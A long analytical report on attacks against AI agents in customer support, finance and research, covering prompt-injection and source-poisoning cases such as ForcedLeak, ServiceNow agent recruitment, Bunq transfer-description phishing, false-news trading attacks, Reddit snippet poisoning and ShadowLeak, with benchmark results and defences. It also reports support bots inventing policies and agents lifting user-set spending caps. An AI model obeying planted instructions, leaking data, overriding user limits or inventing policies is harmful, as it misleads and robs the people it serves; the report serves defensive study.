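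In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce presented this repair as a way to keep data from leaving after an injection had let an attacker take over an agent. Preventing theft therefore depended on the link filter, which SalesBleed's DNS technique evaded. Strangers could still write to the CRM, and an agent that read their submissions could still query other customers' records.

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Capsule Security found that attackers could extract company data through public forms in both Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Ravia, whose company found EchoLeak, had earlier called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. The vendors fixed each flaw, but a company that waits for the next fix is relying on researchers to find the next flaw before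 attackers do.

Like the EchoLeak email, a planted submission stays where an agent can find it again, even after the vendor has blocked the route the data left by. The Hacker News therefore passed on advice to search existing records for submissions that contain unusual instructions. A company can also limit the data an agent's query returns, since an agent asked to sort new enquiries rarely needs to read the value of every open deal.

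### A ticket that recruits other agents

A company might respond by giving the agent that reads tickets very few tools, but that helps only if the agent can't use other agents' tools. *When AI Turns on Its Team* (2025), by Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni, examines this problem in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use to handle IT, staff and customer requests.

ServiceNow's agents can find one another and hand over work. For example, an agent that categorises tickets can ask another agent to update a record. In Costello's attack, a user with few rights writes instructions into a ticket. When an employee with greater rights asks an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent reads the instructions. It lacks the tools to carry them out, so it recruits an agent that has those tools.

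By default, the recruited agent works with the permissions of the employee who started the task, so the person who wrote the ticket can use the permissions of whoever opens it. Costello showed that such an attack could copy confidential records, change data or give the attacker's account an administrator role. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection switched on.

ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. Its position was defensible, since customers want agents to pass work to each other and administrators can restrict this. But the default settings put agents in the same team and made them discoverable, so customers could be exposed without having chosen those settings. ServiceNow would not patch behaviour it considered correct, so customers had to separate the agents into smaller teams and require human approval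 for the powerful ones.

The ticket-reading agent would have looked safe if judged only by its own tools. A company assessing an agent's access should also consider the tools of every agent it can call and the rights of every employee who might ask it to read a ticket.

### BodySnatcher

Costello found another ServiceNow vulnerability, which attackers could exploit without planting text. He named it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420) and published it in January 2026, after ServiceNow had fixed it in October 2025.

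ServiceNow lets employees reach its virtual agent through outside chat services, such as messaging apps. These services authenticated themselves to the platform with a secret, which Costello found was the same for every ServiceNow customer. The platform also identified the employee by email address.

An outsider who knew the shared secret and an administrator's email address could therefore impersonate that administrator to the agent without a password or two-factor code. Costello used this to make an AI agent create a new account with full administrator rights. ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

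Even a model with perfect resistance to injection would have done the same thing, because the request appeared to come from an administrator and was one that administrators are allowed to make. As at Meta, the surrounding software had treated an email address as proof of identity. The agent let the impostor do more than an older chatbot with a fixed menu would have, because it could create records across the platform on request.

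### Invented policies

Support agents can also cause losses when everyone involved is honest. The best-known legal case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with the correct rule.

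Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had failed to take reasonable care that the answer was accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

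The case is famous, but its legal weight is limited because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't examine how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence of how often language models get policies wrong. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and a company would be unwise to expect a different ruling elsewhere.

A language model was certainly the source of an invented policy at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. In April 2025 some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to support and received an AI-generated reply, signed "Sam", that cited a nonexistent new policy limiting each subscription to one device. The user posted the reply online, and other customers said they were cancelling.

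Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and explained that Sam was an AI. The logouts came from a fault in a recent change to how the product handled logins. Cursor refunded the user and said it would label AI answers in its support email.

The invented policy did damage because it was plausible. Software companies do limit the number of devices a customer can use, and the answer explained what the user was seeing. It also hid the real fault, since a customer who believed it had no reason to report a bug. Injection filters would not have helped, because no attacker was involved. Cursor's bot needed a way to check that a policy existed before announcing it, and to hand the question to a person when it found none.

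### Getting it right every time

One successful demonstration is weak evidence of how well an agent will do a job it repeats thousands of times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *τ-bench* to address this problem. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent has a policy document and tools to read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left.

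The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of $k$ separate attempts. It is much stricter than pass@k, which programmers use for code generation and which counts a task as solved if any one of $k$ attempts works. Pass@k suits code generation because a programmer can discard failed attempts, which a customer who receives one can't do.

If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes, averaged over the tasks:

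$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If an agent completes a refund task in 6 of 8 attempts, its success rate is 75%. Its pass^4 for that task is only about 21%, because 15 of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts contain no failure.

The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of success on every task. Its true pass^4 is $0.75^4$, or about 32%. Another agent always completes three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^4 is 75%. A company can send the tasks the second agent fails to a person, but the first agent could fail on any task.

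In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecoms help desk where the customer also has to take actions, such as changing a phone setting. GPT-4.1 completed only 34% of those tasks, but by December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 98.7% for GPT-5.2.

An agent with that score could still cause problems at scale. If failures were spread evenly over all tasks, pass^8 would be $0.987^8$, or about 90%. The real figure would be higher if failures clustered in a few hard tasks, as they usually do. OpenAI also reported the score itself, from a test in which the simulated customer isn't trying to cheat.

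*τ-Knowledge* (2026), the harder successor, is closer to the situation in which Cursor's bot failed. It gives the agent a bank's collection of about 700 documents, and the agent has to find the relevant rules before acting on them. At its release early that year, the best model completed about 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt, and results fell sharply over repeated attempts. Later models may well do better, but near-perfect scores with a short policy in the context clearly didn't carry over to a large, untidy set of documents, which is what most companies have.

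### Keeping customers' data confidential

An agent can complete its tasks and still tell people things they shouldn't know. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Salesforce researchers, describes how an assistant called Muse gave out strangers' bank balances during testing, in the middle of a chat about fishing.

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), also from Salesforce, measured the problem more systematically. The benchmark gives agents sales and customer service tasks in a CRM system filled with realistic invented data. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when one message contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask the customer for missing details.

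Some of the test questions asked for information the agent should have withheld, such as another customer's details or internal company figures. Without specific guidance, the agents almost never refused. Adding a confidentiality instruction to the prompt made them refuse more often, but they also completed fewer ordinary tasks.

These results are from the models of early 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. But the trade-off arises because an agent told to be discreet must decide whether each request is legitimate, and its context may not contain the facts it needs. Those facts are often available to the surrounding code. If a customer has logged in, the order tool can return only that customer's orders, so the agent has no other records to disclose.

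## Financial analysis agents: distorted conclusions, misdirected payments and compounding errors

A financial analysis agent works in steps, each using the result of the one before. Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent whether to keep buying from a supplier and whether to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent collects the supplier's published accounts, recent news, the invoice and the record of past payments. It copies figures from these documents, calculates ratios such as debt to earnings, compares them with last year's, and writes a recommendation. In some companies, it then prepares the payment. At an investment firm, the last step might be a trade.

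Outsiders write most of the material at the start of the chain, from the supplier's accounts to the text of payment references.

### Wrong actions and distorted analysis

When an agent pays the wrong account or buys the wrong share, the transaction leaves a record outside the agent, such as a bank statement or a trade confirmation. An accountant who compares the bank statement with the invoices can find a mistaken payment even if the agent conceals it in its report, though the money may be gone by then.

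An agent can also do harm by describing a failing supplier as healthy. This takes no unusual tool calls, so its log contains only the usual steps of opening the right documents and writing a report. A reader would have to redo part of the work to notice anything wrong. The loss comes later, when a manager relies on the report and places a large order, which the company records as the manager's decision.

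Two common safeguards therefore help less than they seem to. Read-only access stops an agent from paying anyone, but the agent can still produce a distorted report. Human approval is also weak if the approver has only the agent's own text to judge by.

An attacker can distort an analysis by planting an instruction or only a false fact. In the second case, the model works as its developer intended but relies on bad evidence.

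### A two-cent bank transfer

Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how an attacker could have used it for phishing. The attacker sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions for the model in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, the app fetched the transfer and added it to the model's context. The assistant then showed the customer what looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

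Like the Slack message in the SalesBleed attack, the request came from a source the victim already trusted, and the assistant could make it more convincing by mentioning real transactions. The assistant didn't need a tool that moves money, because it only had to persuade the customer. Any resulting payment might have looked like the customer's own.

Bunq's filters against prompt injection caught a crude attempt with high confidence but missed one that resembled ordinary transaction data. This account comes from Blue41, a security company that worked with the bank. Blue41 sells software for monitoring AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that filters fall short. The account describes a controlled demonstration and reports no victims. Blue41 says it checked with Bunq that the repairs worked.

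One fix they discussed was to keep transaction descriptions out of the context when a question doesn't require them. The assistant needs only amounts and dates to total this month's spending, but it needs the description to tell a customer what a payment was for, so the bank can reduce the exposure but not eliminate it. The bank can also stop the assistant from producing links or asking for passwords, whatever the question.

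A second bank's assistant had a more serious flaw. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an unnamed business bank whose web page displayed the model's answers without making any code in them harmless. An attacker who got the model to repeat a piece of code could run it in the customer's browser, a decades-old type of attack called cross-site scripting (XSS). The code could then send requests to the bank as the logged-in customer. The researchers thought multi-factor authentication was the only remaining obstacle to emptying the account.

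The researchers delivered the code in an invoice PDF, as white text on a white background. They also tried payment references, where banking rules forbid the characters such code requires. They disguised those characters, split the code across two one-cent transfers and relied on the model to reassemble it. This second demonstration is weaker because they repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own question. They did so because they were using their company's real account and didn't want to send many suspicious payments.

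The bank at first thought the flaw could affect only the person typing into the chat. It fixed the flaw on 15 July 2026, two days after the report, apparently by displaying the model's answers as plain text. This ordinary software fix works even if the model still follows planted instructions. Bunq's phishing problem had no equally simple fix, because the harmful output was a readable message, which is what the assistant is meant to produce.

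### False news and changed trades

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a test of AI agents that trade on the news. Such agents are now available to the public. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts.

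The attacker can only publish posts where the agent's news feed will pick them up, and can't see the agent's instructions, query the model or alter any market data. The agent receives a day's prices and indicators for one stock, its current position, its buying power and some news, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

An attack counts as successful if it changes the action or the number of shares. Let $m$ be the market data, $x$ the ordinary news, $A$ the planted item and $\pi$ the agent's decision. Over $R$ repeated runs,

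$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi^{(r)}(m,\, x \oplus A) \neq \pi^{(0)}(m,\, x)\right]$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the item to the news, $\pi^{(0)}$ is the decision without it, and the bracket counts 1 when the two decisions differ. In 150 control runs with nothing planted, the decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, to make decisions about 15 US stocks. Planted information changed 62% of its decisions, while planted commands changed 14%. Two short false reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and the other of a finance chief admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run.

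The gap shows that testing whether a model obeys planted commands can miss most of the risk to a trading agent. But it doesn't show that prompt injection is a minor problem in finance, because the commands were stock phrasings from earlier research and the agent had no tools it could be made to misuse. Excluding the commands that required a tool raises the 14% figure to 16%.

The agent's decision to sell may not have been a mistake, since a human trader who believed that the chief executive had been arrested would probably sell too. But a human trader would first check the story against other sources, and this agent had no tool for doing so. The experiment therefore tests an agent that can only believe the news or ignore it, and may overstate the danger to an agent that can look up a second source.

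The agent seems to have judged reports by their style. In one test, the false arrest report worked every time, but removing its named source or its markers of urgency reduced the success rate to zero, although the claim stayed the same. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports" reduced the rate by 60% to 80%. These comparisons used one stock for each report and five runs, so the exact figures mean little. The results are still consistent with the finding, described earlier, that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds. If a company filtered out confident, urgent reports with named sources, it would also lose real breaking news, which looks the same.

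A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when its real indicators already favoured buying. Of the decisions changed by planted reports based on real kinds of market event, 87% went in the direction the attacker intended. Mixing the false report in with as many as 240 other headlines made no difference, though those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted it.

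Wang and Saxena then tried five strong attacks on better models. The table gives the share of decisions each type changed.

| Model | False company news | Shift in sentiment | Fake indicators | Several fake sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

Each figure comes from only five stocks and three runs per attack, so small differences between models don't mean much. GPT-4o could compare the fake indicators with the real ones in its context, but it had nothing to check a false report of an arrest against and treated it as true almost every time. GPT-5 ignored the false company news on the two stocks it had not been planning to buy, but was still misled on the other three.

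The way a test presents the attack can make a model look safer than it is. In most runs, the planted item was labelled as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every item labelled this way. When the researchers put the same items at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines, 46% of them changed the model's decision. The other three models in that comparison, from OpenAI and Google, changed their decisions in 60% to 72% of runs. A buyer who sees a score of zero should ask whether the suspect text was labelled in the test.

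They also divided the work among several agents. Attacks changed about 9% of trades when three analysts reported to a central decision-maker, and 74% when the agents debated each other. In both designs, and in a third where the agents worked in sequence, the false story still appeared in an intermediate agent's output. Even when the final agent didn't trade on it, a manager who read the analysts' reports would have read the false story, a harm that a count of trades doesn't include.

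### What false information costs

A false report that changes a trade doesn't necessarily lose money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, with an agent that had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single planted item made little difference. A sustained campaign of false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but it also exposed the account to larger falls along the way. A campaign of false arrest reports cost $309 on average because the agent missed gains. A customer who watched only the balance could therefore miss the attack.

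Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, found a clearer drop in returns when fake stories replaced real news about selected companies. They tested an agent that chose its own tools and next steps, trading about 100 large US stocks, many of them in technology, over one October. It gained 11.6% with real news, 7.8% without a news feed and 5.3% with the fake stories. One month is too short to separate skill from luck, and the test left out trading fees.

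The real news also added risk, even without an attacker. It more than doubled the volatility of the agent's returns, and at one point the agent held about 80% of its money in a single stock, compared with a peak of 39% without the news. An investor might consider this a worse result despite the higher return. A limit on the share of the portfolio in any one stock would have prevented this concentration and would also reduce the effect of false news.

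### Payments to the wrong recipient

A company can write an exact rule for payments more easily than for analysis. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested what such a rule adds by replaying 4,371 attacks on 14 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The attacks came from a public contest that offered cash prizes to anyone who could talk an AI payment agent into sending money where it shouldn't. By contrast, AgentDojo, an older test suite with banking tasks, used attacks written by its own designers.

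Every model received the attacks in two versions of a simulated bank. The first version carried out any transfer the model requested, while the second used ordinary code to check each request against a fixed policy first. In the three settings with a list of approved recipients, the first version sent 140 payments to unlisted recipients in 76,842 attempts, and the second sent none in 69,297.

The code let through more than 25,000 payments to approved recipients and blocked 187 transfer requests, 148 of them because the recipient was forbidden.

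The 140 payments amount to about 0.2% of attempts, so the models usually refused to pay strangers on their own. Half of the payments came from 2 of the 790 contest sessions behind these attacks, and many came from attempts that used a forged receipt. A low average rate gives a company little protection once someone has found an approach that works.

Uchibeke based his study on a product his company makes, and the result of zero is close to what one would expect from code that compares a name with a list. The attackers also talked to the agent directly, so the test did not cover instructions hidden in invoices. The test is still a useful demonstration because it used the same attacks on the same models with and without the rule.

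The rule doesn't check whether the company owes the money. In the strictest of the three settings, where the policy allowed one recipient, the models requested a payment in 79% of attempts, nearly always to that recipient. The study didn't assess which of those payments were legitimate. A dishonest supplier on a company's list could submit an invoice for goods it never delivered, and the payment would pass a check on the recipient. Accountants deal with this by matching the invoice to the order and to a record of delivery. Code can do the same, provided the supplier can't write to those records.

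The agent must also be unable to change the list of approved payees. The business bank's assistant that Positive Security tested could add a new payee when asked, and an agent with that ability could approve an attacker and then pay them. Spending limits have the same weakness. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed policies that users had set and lifted their spending caps. A bank or payment service can enforce a cap in its own system and require the account holder to make any changes there.

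Attackers have apparently begun using hidden text to obtain payments. According to the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), the security company Zscaler found two active campaigns in which malicious websites made AI agents pay without authorisation, causing financial losses. The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, so the losses in particular should be checked against Zscaler's own account.

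### Compounding errors

Suppose an analysis takes 20 steps, such as copying a figure, converting a currency or calculating a ratio, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that the whole analysis is free of errors is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

About 18 in every 100 analyses would then contain a mistake. To bring this down to 1 in 100, each step would need to be right about 99.95% of the time. The 99% is an assumption, and real steps differ in difficulty. If 19 steps were 99.9% reliable and one was only 85% reliable, about 17 in 100 analyses would contain a mistake, almost the same as before, but a company could remove most of the errors by checking that one step.

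Errors are independent if an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. In financial work, they often aren't independent. If an agent reads a table of accounts as being in millions when it is in thousands, it will get every figure from that table wrong. Errors are then concentrated in fewer analyses, so more than 82% of analyses are error-free, but the rest contain many errors. If each of the 20 steps is still right 99% of the time overall, the share of error-free analyses must lie between 80%, when no two errors occur in the same analysis, and 99%, when all the errors fall in the same 1% of analyses.

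The calculation also gives a harmless error, such as a wrong page number, the same weight as a wrong debt figure early in the chain, which can affect every ratio that uses it and reverse the recommendation.

Accountants catch many errors by reconciliation, which means comparing two figures that ought to agree. A company's assets should equal its liabilities plus its shareholders' equity, and the sales of its divisions should add up to its total sales. Ordinary code can make these comparisons after the agent has extracted the figures. If such checks caught 80% of the errors and someone corrected each one, the error rate at each step would fall from 1% to 0.2%, and the share of clean analyses would rise to

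$$0.998^{20} \approx 0.96$$

The checks don't catch errors that affect both sides equally. If the agent reads every figure in the accounts as a thousand times its true value, assets will still equal liabilities plus equity. Comparing the result with last year's accounts would expose that mistake. A supplier that invents its figures can also make them add up, so the company needs evidence from someone else, such as a bank or an auditor.

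An obvious check for a trading agent is to compare its count of the shares it owns with the trading tool's records. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, a compromised data tool showed Apple's share price falling by 60%. The agent bought nine shares, then sold everything the next day when the price appeared to recover. On the third day it still counted the nine Apple shares as its own and did nothing. An attacker had supplied the false prices, but the agent made the mistake about the shares itself. The trading tool had worked normally, so checking its records would have corrected the error.

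In another test, the researchers falsified the share count an agent saw when it looked up its holdings, so that it always appeared to own a certain stock. The agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, kept selling that stock. Because the set-up allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares that the seller must later buy back), the agent's debt grew in a rising market, and its $5,000 shrank to about $1,929.

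An outsider who can only post news couldn't make that change, since it requires access to the software around the agent. But an ordinary synchronisation fault could produce the same wrong number. A separate log recorded the real trades correctly throughout the experiment, but nothing compared the agent's figure with it. Code that made this comparison before each order could have stopped the agent after the first mismatch.

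### Customers' own agents

Banks also have to deal with agents they didn't build. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed a report by the news site Axios that large US banks were detecting unauthorised activity in customers' accounts by outside AI agents the banks hadn't vetted. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' terms of service.

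A correct password shows only that somebody has the customer's details. An identical payment request can come from the customer, an agent doing what the customer asked, or an agent following an instruction planted on a web page. Banks detect fraud partly by looking for unusual behaviour, such as very fast clicks or logins from a data centre, but a legitimate agent may behave in the same ways.

A bank could give each agent its own credentials, with narrower rights than the customer's. It would then know when an agent was acting and could let it read balances but not make transfers. However, it still wouldn't know whose instructions the agent was following. In one version of this problem, which Salesforce's researchers call "smuggled instructions", a customer's agent picks up an indirect injection from an email or a review and passes it to a company as the customer's request. Joseph and colleagues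 built a filter that examines the whole conversation for such problems, but it missed 25% of policy violations in the company's own test.

It is also unclear who bears the loss. Aaron Painter, who runs Nametag, a company that sells identity checks, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat a purchase by an authorised agent as the customer's responsibility. His claim is general, and the rules on disputed payments vary by country and type of payment. He advises customers to give an agent read-only access where possible, and otherwise to connect it to a separate account with a limited balance.

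## Automated research agents: planted sources, leaked files and unsupported findings

The trading agents that fell for false news had no way to check a story against other sources. A research agent can run dozens of searches, but it can still be misled because many of them return the same few pages, including some where anyone can post.

Some research agents search for sources, read them and write reports, while others run their own analyses or experiments. OpenAI's Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research are well-known report-writing agents.

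### From question to report

Suppose an office manager asks an agent which antivirus program the company should buy. The agent splits the question into smaller ones about price, detection and customer complaints, then searches for each. It opens some of the results, picks out useful passages, combines them into a report and adds citations. Many agents repeat this process several times, using what they have read to decide what to ask next.

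| Step | What the agent does | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Splits the question and adds follow-up questions | Text from an earlier page can suggest the next question |
| Search | Sends queries to a search engine | Which pages appear, and how high |
| Open | Fetches some of the pages | What each page contains |
| Extract | Selects passages that seem relevant | How closely a passage matches the question |
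| Synthesise | Combines the passages into an argument | What the passages claim, and how confidently |
| Cite | Links claims to pages | Whether a planted claim appears to have a source |

Every page a research agent opens gives the page's author a chance to affect the report. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an attack only requires the agent to read the author's text. An attack on an agent that operates websites usually also has to make the agent click something.

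The survey also warns that a website may be able to recognise an agent's requests and show the agent a different page from the one people see. An employee who followed the citation would then find nothing wrong. The survey's core literature includes no study of this specific attack, so its effectiveness is unclear.

### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

An antivirus company could hide text on a review page telling any AI agent to recommend its product, which would be an indirect prompt injection. The company could also write, in plain view, that the product won a test it never entered. This is source poisoning, which means planting false or misleading claims where an agent will use them as evidence.

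*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) includes both in its account of the threat to research agents, because their job is to read outside documents. A support agent can do much of its work from the company's own records, but a research agent needs outside claims to have anything to report.

A defence against injection doesn't stop source poisoning. A model that never obeyed instructions in a retrieved page would still have to use the page's factual claims, including the false one about the test. A filter for text addressed to an AI would find none, and limiting the agent's tools wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't with a distorted financial report. Similarly, parameterised queries reliably stop SQL injection but don't stop a visitor from entering a false address in a form. To catch a false claim, the agent or its user needs evidence about whether it is true.

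According to *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Nestaas and colleagues found in 2025 that instructions in web pages could change what AI search systems recommended. They described the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating the systems, but all sellers would be better off if nobody did.

### A thirteen-word comment

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested how much an attacker could achieve by posting on a public forum. The researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and cryptocurrency, to the open-source research agents STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google search results and GPT-4o-mini.

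They first ran the agents without an attack. Sites where the public can post, mainly Reddit, supplied between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents found. To see whether the same pages kept coming up, the researchers calculated a recurrence score for each page $u$:

$$\rho_A(u; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{1}\left[u \in R_A(q)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is a set of questions on one topic and $R_A(q)$ is the set of pages that agent $A$ finds for question $q$. A page that comes up for 8 of 16 questions scores 0.5. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a publicly editable page that came up for two or more questions. An attacker can find such pages by trying likely questions in a search engine, without knowing what a particular user will ask.

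For the attack, the researchers added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the search snippet of the most frequent public page. They did this in software that intercepted the search results, so they never changed the live web. They then recorded whether the planted text reached the agent ($E$) and whether the report named the invented product ($M$). No report named it unless the text had reached the agent, so

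$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \cdot \Pr[M \mid E]$$

For Co-STORM this gives $0.606 \times 0.506$, or about 31% of reports.

| Agent | Text reached the agent | Report named the product, when the text reached the agent | Report named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Planting the text on three pages instead of one raised the last figure for all three agents, to 46% for STORM. OmniThink was the most resistant, apparently because it selects only the passages most similar to the question. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, the planted text was at most about 4% of what they read, but they still named the product in 30% to 53% of the runs where that text reached them.

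Results also varied by topic. An invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports its text could reach, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. Each topic had only about 16 questions, so these percentages are rough.

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were already attempting such attacks there. The researchers then asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of its reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

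A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini might be harder to deceive. The researchers didn't attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false information on the real web, but they did compare which pages those agents cite. About 12% of Gemini Deep Research's citations went to sites where the public can post, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's agent. The risk may therefore differ greatly between products, although citations don't show every page an agent reads.

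### Why filters miss the comment

Zhang and colleagues tried several defences. One common filter measures perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It works against older attacks that use garbled strings of characters. But the planted comments were more fluent than genuine Reddit comments, so a filter that discarded high-perplexity text would have removed genuine comments and kept the planted ones.

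Inspecting the finished report didn't work either. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so a poisoned report was more similar to the clean report for the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

Blocking the public sites stopped the attack. The researchers say this makes reports worse, but the measured quality only fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They think the score misses what forum posts contribute, such as first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about how to cancel a subscription, where other customers may know things that aren't on the official page. But a company choosing security software could probably do without information from Reddit.

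An agent could instead require a second, independent source before recommending anything. This requirement would make the attack harder, because a search for an invented company would usually find only the planted comment. However, an attacker who posted on several sites could supply the second source too.

Planted documents can also influence which questions the agent researches next. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of documents whose reasoning led from one to another, so that an agent that read one would search for the claims in the next. With five such documents in the search results, the contamination score averaged 26.4% over 25 questions. This score weights affected claims by type, so it isn't the percentage of reports that were wrong.

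They also found that repeated summarising turned openly slanted material into apparently factual premises. A reader might recognise a slanted opinion and discount it, but would have less reason to question a background fact. Checking each follow-up question against the user's original one reduced the score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten of the questions. That check keeps the agent on topic but doesn't test whether an on-topic claim is true.

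### ShadowLeak

A research agent that reads only public pages has no confidential data to leak. Once a company connects it to private mail, it meets all three conditions for data theft. OpenAI's Deep Research, launched in February 2025 as part of ChatGPT, can search the web and connect to Gmail, GitHub and other services. In June 2025, the security company Radware found that one email could make the agent send out data from a user's inbox. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the attack.

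The attacker sent an email that looked like routine office business but contained instructions for the Deep Research agent, which the sender could hide from a human reader. The attack took effect when the user asked the agent to go through the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read the attacker's email along with a genuine message from the personnel department, then sent the employee's name and address from the genuine message to the attacker's server in a web request. The user didn't approve this and saw no sign of it.

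Radware's first attempts failed because the model refused or the product blocked the suspicious address. After several revisions, the attack worked every time in repeated tests. Anyone who had tested the agent with only a few crude emails would have got a false impression of safety.

EchoLeak, the earlier attack on Microsoft's Copilot, sent data out through the employee's own browser, where the company's network controls might have caught it. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the company's network. Radware also saw no limit on which addresses the agent could contact. A customer therefore had to either rely on OpenAI to block the leak or leave the mailbox disconnected.

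Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* also reported the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as given, so that it couldn't add stolen data to them.

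OpenAI's restriction, like Salesforce's fix after ForcedLeak, blocked only one way to leak data. A Radware researcher later found a way around it and named the new attack ZombieAgent. According to SecurityWeek, the attack could also alter ChatGPT's long-term memory, which let it keep working in later conversations.

A research agent can reveal secrets even without an attacker. If it searches the web for a company that its employer secretly plans to buy, the query itself gives the search provider a hint of the plan. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes MosaicLeaks, a benchmark of 1,001 research tasks that link private company documents to the public web.

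### Hidden text in scientific papers

In mid-2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions for AI systems, typically in white text on a white background. The instructions were aimed at peer reviewers, who judge whether a paper deserves publication, because some reviewers give papers to a chatbot and use its answer. The journal *Nature* separately found 18 such papers, all in computer science, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

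Some people defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap would have worked just as well with a neutral instruction. The article also argues that the count of 18 is too low, because authors could hide text during review and remove it before making the paper public.

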